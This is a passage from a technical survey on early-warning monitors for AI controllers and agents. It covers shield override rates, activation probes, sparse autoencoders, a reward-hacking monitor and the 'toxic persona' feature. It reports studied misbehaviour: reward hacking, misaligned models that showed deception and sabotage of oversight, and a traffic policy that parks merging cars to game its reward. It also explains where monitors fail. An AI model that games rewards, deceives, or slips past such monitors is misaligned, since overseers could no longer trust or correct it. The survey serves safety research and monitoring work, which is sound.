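Four steps before death, the A3C agent's margin was already well below its average, while the APE-X agent's was still close to average and fell only in the last few steps. Atari agents typically act about 15 times a second, so four steps last roughly a quarter of a second. That might be enough time for an automatic backup, but not for the human overseers Grushin and colleagues have in mind.

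Averages also don't show how many deaths came without warning. The proxy was in the top 5% of its values just before 47% of the A3C agent's deaths and 22% of the APE-X agent's, well above the 5% expected by chance. But an alarm set at that level would still miss 53% of the A3C agent's deaths and 78% of the APE-X agent's. It would also go off on one step in 20, or about 100 times in a game of 2,000 steps.

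The longer paper suggests that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the A3C agent's losses. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes a supervisor could save the ship with one step left.

The lookup table was fairly accurate. In held-out data from Pong and BeamRider, the loss stayed within its estimated 95% limit in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. But because the limit describes the effect of random actions, a margin of 3 means only that three random actions would probably do little harm. It doesn't show that the policy's next three actions are safe.

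The definition of true criticality also works poorly for a policy that is itself about to cause the accident. If a vehicle is steering into a pillar, replacing its actions with random ones loses little and may even save it. Grushin and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect the proxy to remain high, because the network has learned from similar situations that the choice of action matters. The BeamRider results partly support this expectation. Grushin and colleagues considered comparing the policy with an optimal one instead, but finding an optimal policy may be impossible in practice. It remained unclear how well the margins carry over from a simulator to the real world and whether they help human operators.

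### Small errors instead of random ones

For a robot arm, a random action may be a wild jerk that a trained policy would almost never make. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, therefore measure the worst effect that a small error could have:

C(s) = max over small δ of [ Q(s, a + δ) − Q(s, a) ].

Here, a is the action that an expert demonstrated, δ is the error, and Q is a learned score that increases as failure becomes more likely. A second policy, trained with RL, estimates the maximum by searching for the most damaging small error. The robot policies themselves learned by imitating demonstrations.

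In a simulated hammering task, the score rose while the gripper was lining up with the handle, before it touched anything. A slight misalignment at that stage can make the robot drop the hammer. The gap between the best and average action values, which is closely related to Grushin and colleagues' proxy, missed this phase and peaked during contact instead.

The comparison comes from a single demonstration, and Ciftci and colleagues mainly used the scores to select and weight training data, not to raise alarms. The comparison still shows a weakness in the gap measure, which can be large because of actions the policy would never take.

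No measure of criticality gives the chance that the policy will make a mistake. Lining up with the handle is critical on every run, so an alarm based only on criticality would go off every time, including on the many runs that go well.

### Repeated actions

A controller can also fail through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent searching a website for young cats in Seattle. The location box already contained "Columbus, OH", and the agent added its text to the end instead of replacing what was there. At step 3 the agent submitted the combined text without checking it. It then repeatedly tried to retype the location, with the same result.

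Each attempt was a well-formed action, and a predictor based on the model's confidence in its words never crossed its alarm threshold. A predictor based on the agent's behaviour crossed its threshold at step 6, as repeated actions built up. The environment's guard stopped the run ten steps later, after the third identical typing action.

The behavioural alarm still came three steps after the mistake. That is early enough on a website, where retyping mostly wastes time, but it may be too late in a vehicle.

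Pan and colleagues stress that this is one run and that the two kinds of signal complement each other overall. They compared several signals on 1,576 runs by four language models. The table shows the share of failing runs that each signal caught between the decisive mistake and the end of the run, when the threshold allowed it to stop at most 5% or 20% of successful runs:

| Signal | At most 5% of successes stopped | At most 20% of successes stopped |
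|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled actions | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Confidence stated by the model | 6.9% | 21.1% |
| Predictor using word-level confidence | 20.5% | 41.1% |
| Predictor using behaviour | 19.0% | 43.0% |

Action entropy did badly, partly because an alarm before the mistake counted as a miss. But a predictor that combined many confidence measurements did almost as well as the behavioural one. It was better over the first 40% of a run, with an AUROC of 0.72 against 0.68. The behavioural predictor was better over the last fifth, with 0.76 against 0.71, because it had more behaviour to use by then.

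These agents are language models, and an RL controller may repeat itself for good reasons, such as holding a steady speed. Repetition without progress is more suspicious. For the delivery vehicle, a natural indicator would be the number of steps since it last reached a new closest point to its goal, which an operator could calculate from position readings alone.

### What a shield override shows

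A shield records both the action the policy proposed and the action the system carried out. The override rate is the share of steps on which the two differ. A low rate is evidence that the policy rarely proposes unsafe actions. In a safety case, this claim is separate from the claim that the vehicle avoids collisions.

Many shields replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one, so the size of the correction also measures how far the proposed action was from being safe. If the safe limit on acceleration is 1.0, proposals of 1.1 and 3.0 each count as one override, but the corrections are 0.1 and 2.0. When an action combines several quantities, such as force and turning rate, engineers have to put them on a common scale before adding up the differences. Otherwise the choice of units determines which quantity dominates the total.

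An override doesn't prove that an accident was about to happen. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) blocks an action whenever a violation is possible in its simplified model of the world, so it may block actions that would have been safe in the real world.

The override rate also combines how often the vehicle gets into difficult situations with how it behaves in them. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) sorts states into four categories that help to separate the two. In a "safe" state, every action has an acceptably low risk. In a "critical" state, some actions are too risky, and in a "dangerous" state, all of them are. In an "unsafe" state, the violation has already happened. The risk calculation assumes that the system takes the safest available actions afterwards, so retraining the policy does not change a state's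 category.

An engineer can then write

override rate = share of steps in critical or dangerous states × share of those steps with an override.

If a vehicle spends 2% of its steps in difficult states and the shield overrides 10% of those steps, the override rate is 0.2% of all steps. A rise to 0.4% could mean that the vehicle now spends 4% of its steps in difficult states and handles them as before. It could also mean that the shield now overrides 20% of the difficult steps, which would point more directly to a problem with the policy. These causes can overlap, because a worse policy may also get into difficult states more often.

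An override is usually a late warning for the run in progress. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most shields of this type intervene only when the policy is about to take an unsafe action. Overrides are more useful as an early sign when engineers track their rate over many runs, as an airline can track stall warnings across its flights.

### When the shield changes the count

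Two shields can give very different counts for the same policy. Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, tested an existing shield, VRL, and their own, Aegis, on RL policies for eight simulated control tasks. In 1,000 runs per task, neither shield allowed a single violation. VRL nevertheless stepped in 473 times on average, and Aegis only 313 times. Four of the tasks show how widely the counts varied:

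| Task | Runs with a violation, no shield | VRL overrides | Aegis overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 296 | 232 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 47 | 1,941 | 1,133 |
| Driving in a narrow lane | 60 | 292 | 139 |
| Four-car platoon | 7 | 18 | 17 |

On the driving task, switching the shield from VRL to Aegis would more than halve the override rate, even if the policy stayed the same. The override count also doesn't measure how dangerous a policy would be without its shield. The quadcopter policy broke its safety limits in almost four times as many unshielded runs as the pole-balancing policy, but VRL overrode the quadcopter policy less than a sixth as often.

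The rate is even harder to interpret when the shield keeps learning from new data during use, like the one described in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026). To handle this, engineers could keep a fixed copy of the original shield and count how many of the new proposals it would have blocked.

An unchanged shield can mislead too, if the machine changes. The simulated vehicle of Stolz and colleagues has to stay further from each obstacle than its braking distance, which is

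mass × speed² / (2 × braking force).

At a speed of 2, with a mass of 1 and a braking force of 2, the stopping distance is 1. If wear reduces the braking force to 1, the stopping distance doubles, but a shield that still uses the old figure will let the vehicle come within 1 of the obstacle.

In the simulations, outdated shields allowed collisions, mainly when the brakes were weak or the vehicle was heavy. Correcting the shield eliminated the collisions. With weak brakes, it also raised the override rate, so an engineer watching only that rate could have mistaken the improvement for a decline in safety. A lighter vehicle and stronger acceleration also led to more overrides, but the vehicle reached its goal at least as often as before.

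### An override rate per 1,000 kilometres

Suppose that a fleet drives 10,000 kilometres in March and the same distance in April, with the same policy and the same shield:

| Month | Motorway | City | Total overrides | Overrides per 1,000 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 8,000 km, 16 overrides | 2,000 km, 20 overrides | 36 | 3.6 |
| April | 5,000 km, 10 overrides | 5,000 km, 50 overrides | 60 | 6.0 |

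If overrides occur independently, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root. This is 6 overrides for March, or 0.6 per 1,000 kilometres, and 0.77 per 1,000 kilometres for April. The rate rose by 2.4, and the standard error of this difference is √(36 + 60)/10 ≈ 0.98. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.5 to 4.3, so the increase is probably not due to chance.

But the policy did no worse on either type of road. In both months, it had 2 overrides per 1,000 kilometres on motorways and 10 in the city. The total rose because the fleet did more city driving. The confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for a shift to harder routes.

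Comparing each type of road separately solves this problem but leaves less data for each comparison. The March figure for city driving comes from only 20 overrides, so its standard error is √20/2, or 2.2 per 1,000 kilometres. A true increase from 10 to 12 would be hard to detect.

Overrides also tend to come in bursts. A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can cause a vehicle to oscillate at the edge of the safe region, with a new override each time. If every difficult encounter produces four overrides, March had 9 independent events instead of 36, and April had 15 instead of 60. The standard errors then double, and the interval for the increase becomes −1.4 to 6.2, which includes no change. It is therefore safer to count encounters than individual overrides.

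At the March rate, estimating the override rate with a standard error of 10% of its value requires 100 independent overrides, or about 28,000 kilometres of driving. If overrides come in bursts of four, it requires about 111,000 kilometres. For human takeovers that happen once every 20,000 kilometres, the same precision would require 2 million kilometres. The main reason to count overrides, despite their faults, is that their rate can be estimated from much less driving.

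### Near misses and human takeovers

The number of near misses depends on how a near miss is defined, for example as a time to collision below 1.5 seconds. A shield can also keep the count low while the policy gets worse, because it prevents some near misses by correcting the policy in time. Engineers can check for this by simulating what would have happened if the vehicle had carried out each action the policy proposed, although the results depend on the simulator's accuracy.

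Takeovers depend on the driver as well as the policy. A nervous driver intervenes early, while one who has come to trust the vehicle may wait longer or pay less attention. As with the drone's parachute, an intervention also hides what the controller would have done next. Replaying the situation in a simulator can help show whether the takeover was necessary.

Reporting rules can affect the reported takeover rate more than any change in the vehicle. Suppose a company records 40 takeovers in 100,000 kilometres, a rate of 0.40 per 1,000 kilometres. If it then reports only the takeovers that prevented a collision, leaving out 25 precautionary ones, the reported rate drops to 0.15 although the driving has not changed. If the company kept its original records, it can apply the new rule to earlier months and compare them with later ones on the same basis.

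### Policies that come to rely on the shield

A policy trained with an active shield can come to depend on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) traces this to how shields replace unsafe actions. If the safe limit on acceleration is 1.0, proposals of 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0 can all become 1.0 and earn the same reward. The policy then has no reason to prefer the mildest proposal, or to stay within the limit. When training treats the shield as part of the environment, the agent in effect "learns an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment".

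A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the size of each correction. For one of the two algorithms that Markgraf and colleagues tested, this penalty clearly improved performance in balancing a pendulum and controlling a quadrotor. It slightly reduced performance in a navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles. Comparing override rates between policies trained with and without such a penalty can be misleading, because the penalty directly rewards a low rate.

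An agent trained with a shield does not always come to rely on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents trained with a shield for 1,000 episodes continued to perform well after the researchers switched it off, especially when they withdrew it gradually. But this result is about task performance, and only shielded agents avoided all safety violations.

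A policy that relies on its shield may have a steady override rate and no accidents for months, so engineers cannot tell from either figure what would happen if the shield failed. They can find out by running each new version of the policy in simulation with the shield switched off and counting the violations.

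## Reading warnings inside the network

When a policy's outputs give no warning, engineers with access to the network can examine its activations, the numbers each layer calculates from an input and passes to the next. For example, a vehicle's policy might register an obstacle in a middle layer and still drive on. If the activations change before the behaviour does, an alarm based on them could leave more time to respond.

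### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as "this run will fail", from a network's activations. Engineers build one in four steps:

1. They run the policy many times and record the activations of a chosen layer at every step.
2. They label each run as a success or a failure.
3. They fit a classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The policy itself doesn't change.
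4. In use, they feed the current activations to the classifier at every step and raise an alarm when its output passes a threshold.

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each activation h by a weight w, adds the results to a constant b, and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose there are only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 0.5 and 1.0 give a total of −1.25 and a failure score of 0.22. If the activations later change to 2.0 and 0.5, the total is 1.5 and the score rises to 0.82. Real probes do the same with hundreds or thousands of activations.

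The labels often cover whole runs, because finding the moment each run went wrong takes much more work. Every step of a failing run then counts as "failing", including the steps before anything went wrong. The probe can therefore use anything that failing runs have in common, even if it is unrelated to the failure.

### A probe for robot policies

*SAFE* (2025) describes a probe for vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The models in this study learned from recorded demonstrations, not by RL.

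SAFE reads the network's last layer, just before it produces an action. One version passes the activations e at each step through a small network g and adds up the results:

s_t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).

Because this score can only grow, the alarm threshold has to change during the run. SAFE calculates it from successful runs that the probe was not trained on. At each step, the threshold is the average score of those runs plus a margin, chosen so that only a set share of successful runs, such as 10%, should ever cross it. This assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the threshold. On new tasks they often didn't, and in three of the five test settings SAFE raised more false alarms than the chosen rate.

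In simulation, SAFE had an average AUROC of 0.78 on tasks that were new to the probe. A simpler detector, which compares the current activations with those from past successes and failures, reached 0.74. Measures of the policy's confidence in its own output scored at most 0.62. On a real robot arm, no method exceeded 0.64 on new tasks. The SAFE paper suggests that failures on the real tasks may have been too varied to produce a common pattern in the activations.

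It is also unclear how early the alarms come. In one example from the real robot, SAFE raised the alarm after the arm had frozen, and in another, after an object had slipped out of the gripper. The second alarm came too late to prevent the drop, although it may still stop the robot from carrying on with an empty gripper. For the simulated runs, the team marked when a person would judge that the robot had failed or needed help, and concluded that SAFE could potentially raise the alarm before that point.

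### Predicting what an action will do

A robot can look fine just before it makes a bad move, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also predicts the result of each proposed action. The monitor doesn't read the policy's activations. Its detector scores the current camera images for signs of failure. A predictor then takes the policy's proposed movements and the detector's summary of those images, and estimates what the summary will be after the robot has moved. The detector's scoring rule is applied to this predicted summary too, and the monitor raises an alarm if either score is too high.

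Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with SAFE on a real robot, again using vision-language-action policies. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failing runs that a monitor catches and the share of successful runs that it leaves alone. Time-weighted accuracy is similar but gives less credit for later alarms.

| Task | SAFE, balanced | ReAP, balanced | SAFE, time-weighted | ReAP, time-weighted |
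|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding cloth | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.624 | 0.603 |
| Stacking plates | 0.892 | 0.900 | 0.801 | 0.818 |
| Picking up cubes | 0.681 | 0.800 | 0.572 | 0.718 |

ReAP had the higher balanced accuracy on all three tasks, but the gap was large only for the cubes. On that task, a monitor called FIPER, which combines the novelty of the images with the policy's uncertainty about its actions, also scored 0.800. On the cloth task, SAFE did better when early alarms counted for more.

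Simulation provides better evidence that the proposed action matters. When Liu and colleagues gave the predictor an action from a different run of the same task, its time-weighted accuracy fell from 0.683 to 0.618. A predictor they trained without any information about the action reached at most 0.541.

A monitor outside the policy can do as well as a probe inside it, which is the main lesson for an engineer deciding what to monitor. ReAP might also cope better with retraining, because a camera image keeps its meaning when the policy's weights change, but Liu and colleagues trained and tested it on runs of the same policies. SAFE is faster, adding less than a millisecond per decision, while ReAP's predictor adds about 14 milliseconds. Neither monitor could stop the robot during the real-robot tests, so the results don't show how many failures an alarm would have prevented.

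### Splitting activations into readable features

A probe's score doesn't show why it is high or low, and looking at the activations one by one rarely helps, because a network represents many more quantities than a layer has activations. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that in robot policies, each activation mixes parts of many quantities, and one quantity, such as what the gripper is doing, is spread over several activations.

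A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network with two halves. The encoder turns the activations x into a longer list of numbers f, called features, and the decoder uses the features to rebuild the activations as x̂. In a common version, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalizes active features, so nearly all of them are zero at any moment. A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The sum of the two terms is often lowest when each recurring quantity has its own feature. Some versions set the number of active features directly. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), another study of robot policies, uses 2,048 features and keeps only the 64 strongest at each step.

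Researchers then look at the situations in which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "gripper closing". This interpretation may be wrong or cover only part of what the feature responds to.

### Signs of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. For example, a language model might fill an essay with keywords that an automatic grader rewards with higher scores. The essay may look acceptable, so several groups have searched the model's activations for signs of hacking.

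Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, studied three language models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained two add-ons for each model, one on ordinary instructions and one on a published collection of reward-hacking examples. They list GRPO, an RL algorithm, as the training method. They recorded activations while the models wrote, split them into features with sparse autoencoders, and fitted linear probes to detect which add-on was running. The monitor averages the probes' outputs over the text and four layers.

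They then tested the monitor on add-ons it had never seen, trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. The average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples, though less steadily for one model, Qwen. The monitor's classifications of whole answers also mostly matched those of GPT-4o, a separate language model that judged the text. For models trained on some hacking data, agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect.

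When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the signs often appeared during the reasoning. In Llama the score started high and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end, which leaves less time to respond.

These results are harder to interpret because Wilhelm and colleagues labelled every word from the hacking add-on as hacking, so the probes may have learned to recognize the add-on's general style. A score that is high from the first words, as in Llama, could equally reflect that style or an early decision to cheat. One way to find out would be to give the hacking model tasks with no opportunity to cheat and see whether the score falls. The study also used only one collection of hacking examples, and Wilhelm and colleagues call for tests on other tasks and larger models.

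### A feature that rose before the test scores did

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of this inside OpenAI's GPT-4o.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to measure which features became more active after the model had trained on bad answers. From the 1,000 most promising, it picked the ten that changed the model's behaviour most when adjusted. The strongest was most active on quotes from morally questionable characters, so the paper calls it the "toxic persona" feature.

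The evidence for early warning comes from models trained on different mixtures of good and bad answers. The feature was clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, but the models still scored 0% on a standard set of questions designed to reveal misalignment. Their score rose above zero only with 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code in the mixture.

These were separate models, so the feature rose at a smaller amount of bad data, not at an earlier time. Detecting the onset of reward hacking during a single training run is a different task. The reading at 5% may also have been a false alarm, since those models may have been harmless. Another result suggests that the feature can detect problems that the questions miss. In a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the feature was more active than before and the misalignment score was again 0%, but other tests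 found more deception and sabotage of oversight.

Wang and colleagues also report that the feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, but this is weaker evidence because they had found the feature by looking at nine of the misaligned models. They note that they were looking for a known problem that was easy to grade, and that the training they examined was short. An engineer looking for an unknown problem would find this harder. When Wang and colleagues ranked features without using the misalignment questions, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but a person would have had to recognize it as a bad sign.

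Most of these models learned from example answers. Wang and colleagues also produced the same kind of misalignment with RL, by rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for incorrect answers, but the early-warning evidence comes from GPT-4o.

### What is left after removing run length

Failing runs often last longer than successful ones, and a probe can use this difference without detecting anything about the failure itself. SAFE describes this problem in one of its simulators, where a run ends when the robot succeeds and otherwise continues to a fixed limit, so a detector that only counted steps would have had a perfect score.

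SAFE's formula can give failed runs higher scores just because they are longer. If g has learned nothing and σ(g(e)) is always 0.5, a run that succeeds after 200 steps scores 100, and one that fails after 500 steps scores 250. To prevent this, the team compared all runs of a task at the same step, set by the length of the shortest run.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, measured how far run length can explain a detector's success. They studied a language-model agent that handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers. In most of its failures, the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human. Only 64 of the 660 runs counted as trusted successes.

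Their main detector is a novelty detector for activations, not a trained probe. For each activation, they calculated the average μ and standard deviation σ over successful runs. The score of a step is

z = √( average of ((h − μ)/σ)² over all activations h ),

and the score of a run is the highest score among its steps. Taking the highest score favours long runs. If each normal step has a 2% chance of scoring above some level, a run of 5 steps has a 10% chance of doing so at least once, and a run of 20 steps has a 33% chance.

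The table compares this detector with two that only measure the length of a run:

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Activations | 0.787 |
| Activations, with transcript length removed | 0.679 |

To remove the effect of length, they fitted a line predicting each run's score from the logarithm of its transcript length, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. A long run that scores 1.5 is then normal if long runs usually score 1.5, while a short run that scores 1.4 stands out if short runs usually score 1.2.

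Correcting for transcript length removed more than a third of the detector's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may also reflect the length of runs, because the number of steps predicted failure better than transcript length did. But the correction may also remove too much, since being in trouble may itself make an agent take longer.

Transcript length does not fully explain the detector's performance. In the retail runs, failing transcripts were slightly shorter than successful ones, and the detector still had an AUROC of 0.794. But when Naagarajan and Streif used a different set of runs and looked only at failures without a tool error message, the AUROC was 0.624. An operator would most need to look inside the network to catch those failures.

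A trained probe did about as well as Naagarajan and Streif's detector. On a smaller set of 165 runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.793, and the detector had 0.781 when each run was left out of the averages used to score it. Naagarajan and Streif compare the probe with a higher figure for the detector, 0.842, which comes from scoring successful runs against averages that included those same runs. The probe had only 21 successes to learn from, so it might improve with more data.

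Sparse autoencoders did not isolate the failures either. On the customer-service runs, the best single feature had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.80 for all activations. Naagarajan and Streif conclude that a monitor should use all the activations. However, they had trained the autoencoders only on successful runs, so a pattern that occurs only in failures may not have had its own feature.

The practical rule is to compare every probe with a step counter, which takes almost no compute and needs no access to the network. A probe can score well by tracking run length, but also by recognizing hard tasks instead of failing runs, so both shortcuts need to be checked.

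### When a network has the information but doesn't use it

Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the activations contain some information about failure, which the policy may not use. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examined robot policies and found that probes could read the information linking an instruction to the scene with over 99% accuracy. The problem occurred later, where the network turns this information into an action, so a probe for the information would have missed it.

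Conversely, a probe can predict failure from something that has no effect on the policy. Suppose a delivery vehicle fails mostly at dusk because the site is busiest then. A probe might learn to detect dim light, and it would work until the site's busy hours changed.

Engineers can look for such coincidences with a causal test. They change the feature while the policy is running and see whether the behaviour changes as expected. If changing the "dim light" feature doesn't affect how the vehicle drives, something else must explain the feature's link to failure. If the driving does change as expected, engineers have a reason to expect the link to hold in new conditions, because it comes from the network rather than from how one site operates.

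Wang and colleagues ran a test of this kind and found that strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, while weakening it made misaligned versions behave better. This is stronger evidence than the feature's rise alone, although they had chosen the feature because it had these effects.

Features need causal testing even when they correlate strongly with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that, in language models, the feature most closely associated with a behaviour need not have the largest effect on it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) measured how much success dropped when features were switched off in running robot policies. In one part of the network, the results suggested a general sensitivity to interference rather than effects specific to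 the events the features seemed to represent. A causal test needs a comparison, such as switching off random features, because damaging a network almost anywhere may change what it does.

### Changing a plan in a trained game player

The most complete causal test on a policy trained by RL comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an agent with no built-in planning method had learned to plan.

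The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square of the board, and from which direction. They trained others to predict whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction. Each probe used only the 32 activations at the matching position in the network. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the agent had worked out this information itself. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the plan decoded by the probes became more accurate.

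A linear probe also supplies a way to test cause and effect. Its weights for an answer, such as "never", form a direction w in the space of activations, so adding them should push the network towards that answer:

new activations = old activations + w.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. It normally chose the short route. They added the "never" direction to squares on the short route and a direction of travel at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size.

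| Change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The probes had therefore detected something the agent uses to decide where to go. There is also some evidence that the agent still forms plans in new conditions. The researchers give examples from levels with extra boxes and levels where walls appear or disappear.

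A plan of this kind would make a good leading indicator. A monitor could detect that the agent plans to push a box into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently, and raise an alarm several moves before the push. For a delivery vehicle, the equivalent would be a planned route through an unsafe zone. Bush and colleagues did not build such an alarm. It would give false alarms because the agent revises its plans, and the plans that the probes read are often missing a step.

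### A goal that training got wrong

Some of the most worrying failures come from policies that are competent but pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end, because it had learned to move right.

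Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside an RL policy with a similar fault. It was trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

The researchers looked at 128 grids of activations about halfway through the network and found 11 that marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the policy used them, they replaced these activations with ones from another maze. The policy's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The grids therefore influence the policy mainly through the location of the cheese, but they also carry other information.

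Mini and colleagues could often steer the policy towards a spot with no cheese by raising one activation out of 32,768. But they could not steer it everywhere, and moving the actual cheese worked better than changing all 11 grids. The network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that they did not find.

This limits what an alarm could do with the 11 grids. The policy can ignore the cheese even when the grids mark it, so a monitor that checks whether the network has located the cheese would not detect a problem when the policy heads for the corner. A better alarm would detect which goal the policy is pursuing, but engineers would also need to find what makes it go to the corner.

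Mini and colleagues also used a simpler indicator that doesn't require looking inside the network. From only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, they predicted whether the policy would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for predicting how an agent will behave in new environments from the sequence of tasks it trained on, and tests the method on more than 100 such sequences.

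### How far the causal evidence reaches

Sokoban and the maze are small grid worlds in which a researcher can guess what the network needs to represent, such as the next push or the location of the cheese. This is harder for the delivery vehicle's network. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they left open whether RL agents in general learn to plan.

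The causal evidence for robots so far covers simpler quantities. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that earlier researchers changed the speed and height of a robot's movements by adjusting its activations. A feature that controls speed could support an indicator of unsafe speed, but a speedometer already measures speed.

A causal result is also established for only one network. It may still hold after small changes to the model, since Wang and colleagues found the same feature at work in many versions of GPT-4o, each with a short period of extra training. After longer retraining, engineers would have to search for the feature and test it again before trusting the alarm.

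## Watching the training run for early signs

Retraining can invalidate an alarm, but it gives engineers their earliest chance to catch a problem. During training, developers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, and can test each one long before anyone uses the system. If training takes place in simulation, dangerous behavior harms nobody. Comparing checkpoints also shows whether a problem is growing.

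Developers usually track a training run by its reward. In the plan for the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues assume that the reward shows little beyond whether the vehicle is learning and whether its learning has levelled off. Their team therefore also logs whether the vehicle reached the goal on each training mission, how long it took, whether it collided and how long it spent in unsafe zones. Engineers can also track activation-based signs of reward hacking from one checkpoint to the next.

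### When reward and outcome move apart

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated motorway where an RL policy controls the cars that join from a side road. The developers want short journeys, but the reward is the average speed of all the cars.

Suppose 18 cars are on the motorway, two more are trying to join, and each journey is 2 kilometres long. A car that never joins counts as taking 600 seconds.

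| Checkpoint | Speed of motorway cars | Speed of joining cars | Average speed (rewarded) | Average journey time (intended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16 m/s | 16 m/s | 16 m/s | 125 s |
| Middle | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 100 s |
| Late | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 22.5 m/s | 132 s |

By the late checkpoint, the policy has learned to park the joining cars so that the others never have to slow down. The reward has risen by 12.5% since the middle checkpoint, but the average journey takes 32% longer. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. Comparing the reward with journey times early on would not have revealed the problem, because both improved between the first two checkpoints.

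This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Journey time is still informative because training doesn't use it. If developers added it to the reward, the policy might improve it in an unintended way too, so they need to keep at least one measure out of training. Imrie and colleagues apply the same idea to people by hiding the verification team's test plan from the developers.

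### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

To find out how often this happens, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained RL agents with networks of different sizes on these rewards. With five of the nine, larger networks did worse on the intended outcome, and in four of those five, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size. In the traffic simulation, for example, small networks merged onto the motorway and slightly slowed the other cars, while larger ones stopped and blocked the side road.

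Whether a network counts as worse depends on the chosen outcome. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's medical risk but gave more insulin, so they counted as worse in the study, which used the patient's costs as the intended outcome.

An abrupt shift is hard to predict by extending a trend. But these shifts appeared between networks that the team had trained separately, so they are mainly a warning about moving to a larger network. Single runs provide some evidence too. In the Atari game, the measured and intended rewards rose together at first, then the intended reward fell as training continued.

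To detect a shift without measuring the outcome, Pan and colleagues compared each new policy with a small, trusted one. They measured how much the two policies' action probabilities differed in the situations that the new policy reached. Across five tasks, AUROC varied from 0.45 to 0.89 for a detector that used the average difference, and from 0.57 to 0.88 for one that used the range. These figures come from only 10 to 23 policies per task. The approach also has the same weakness as novelty detection, because a policy that has improved will differ from the trusted one too.

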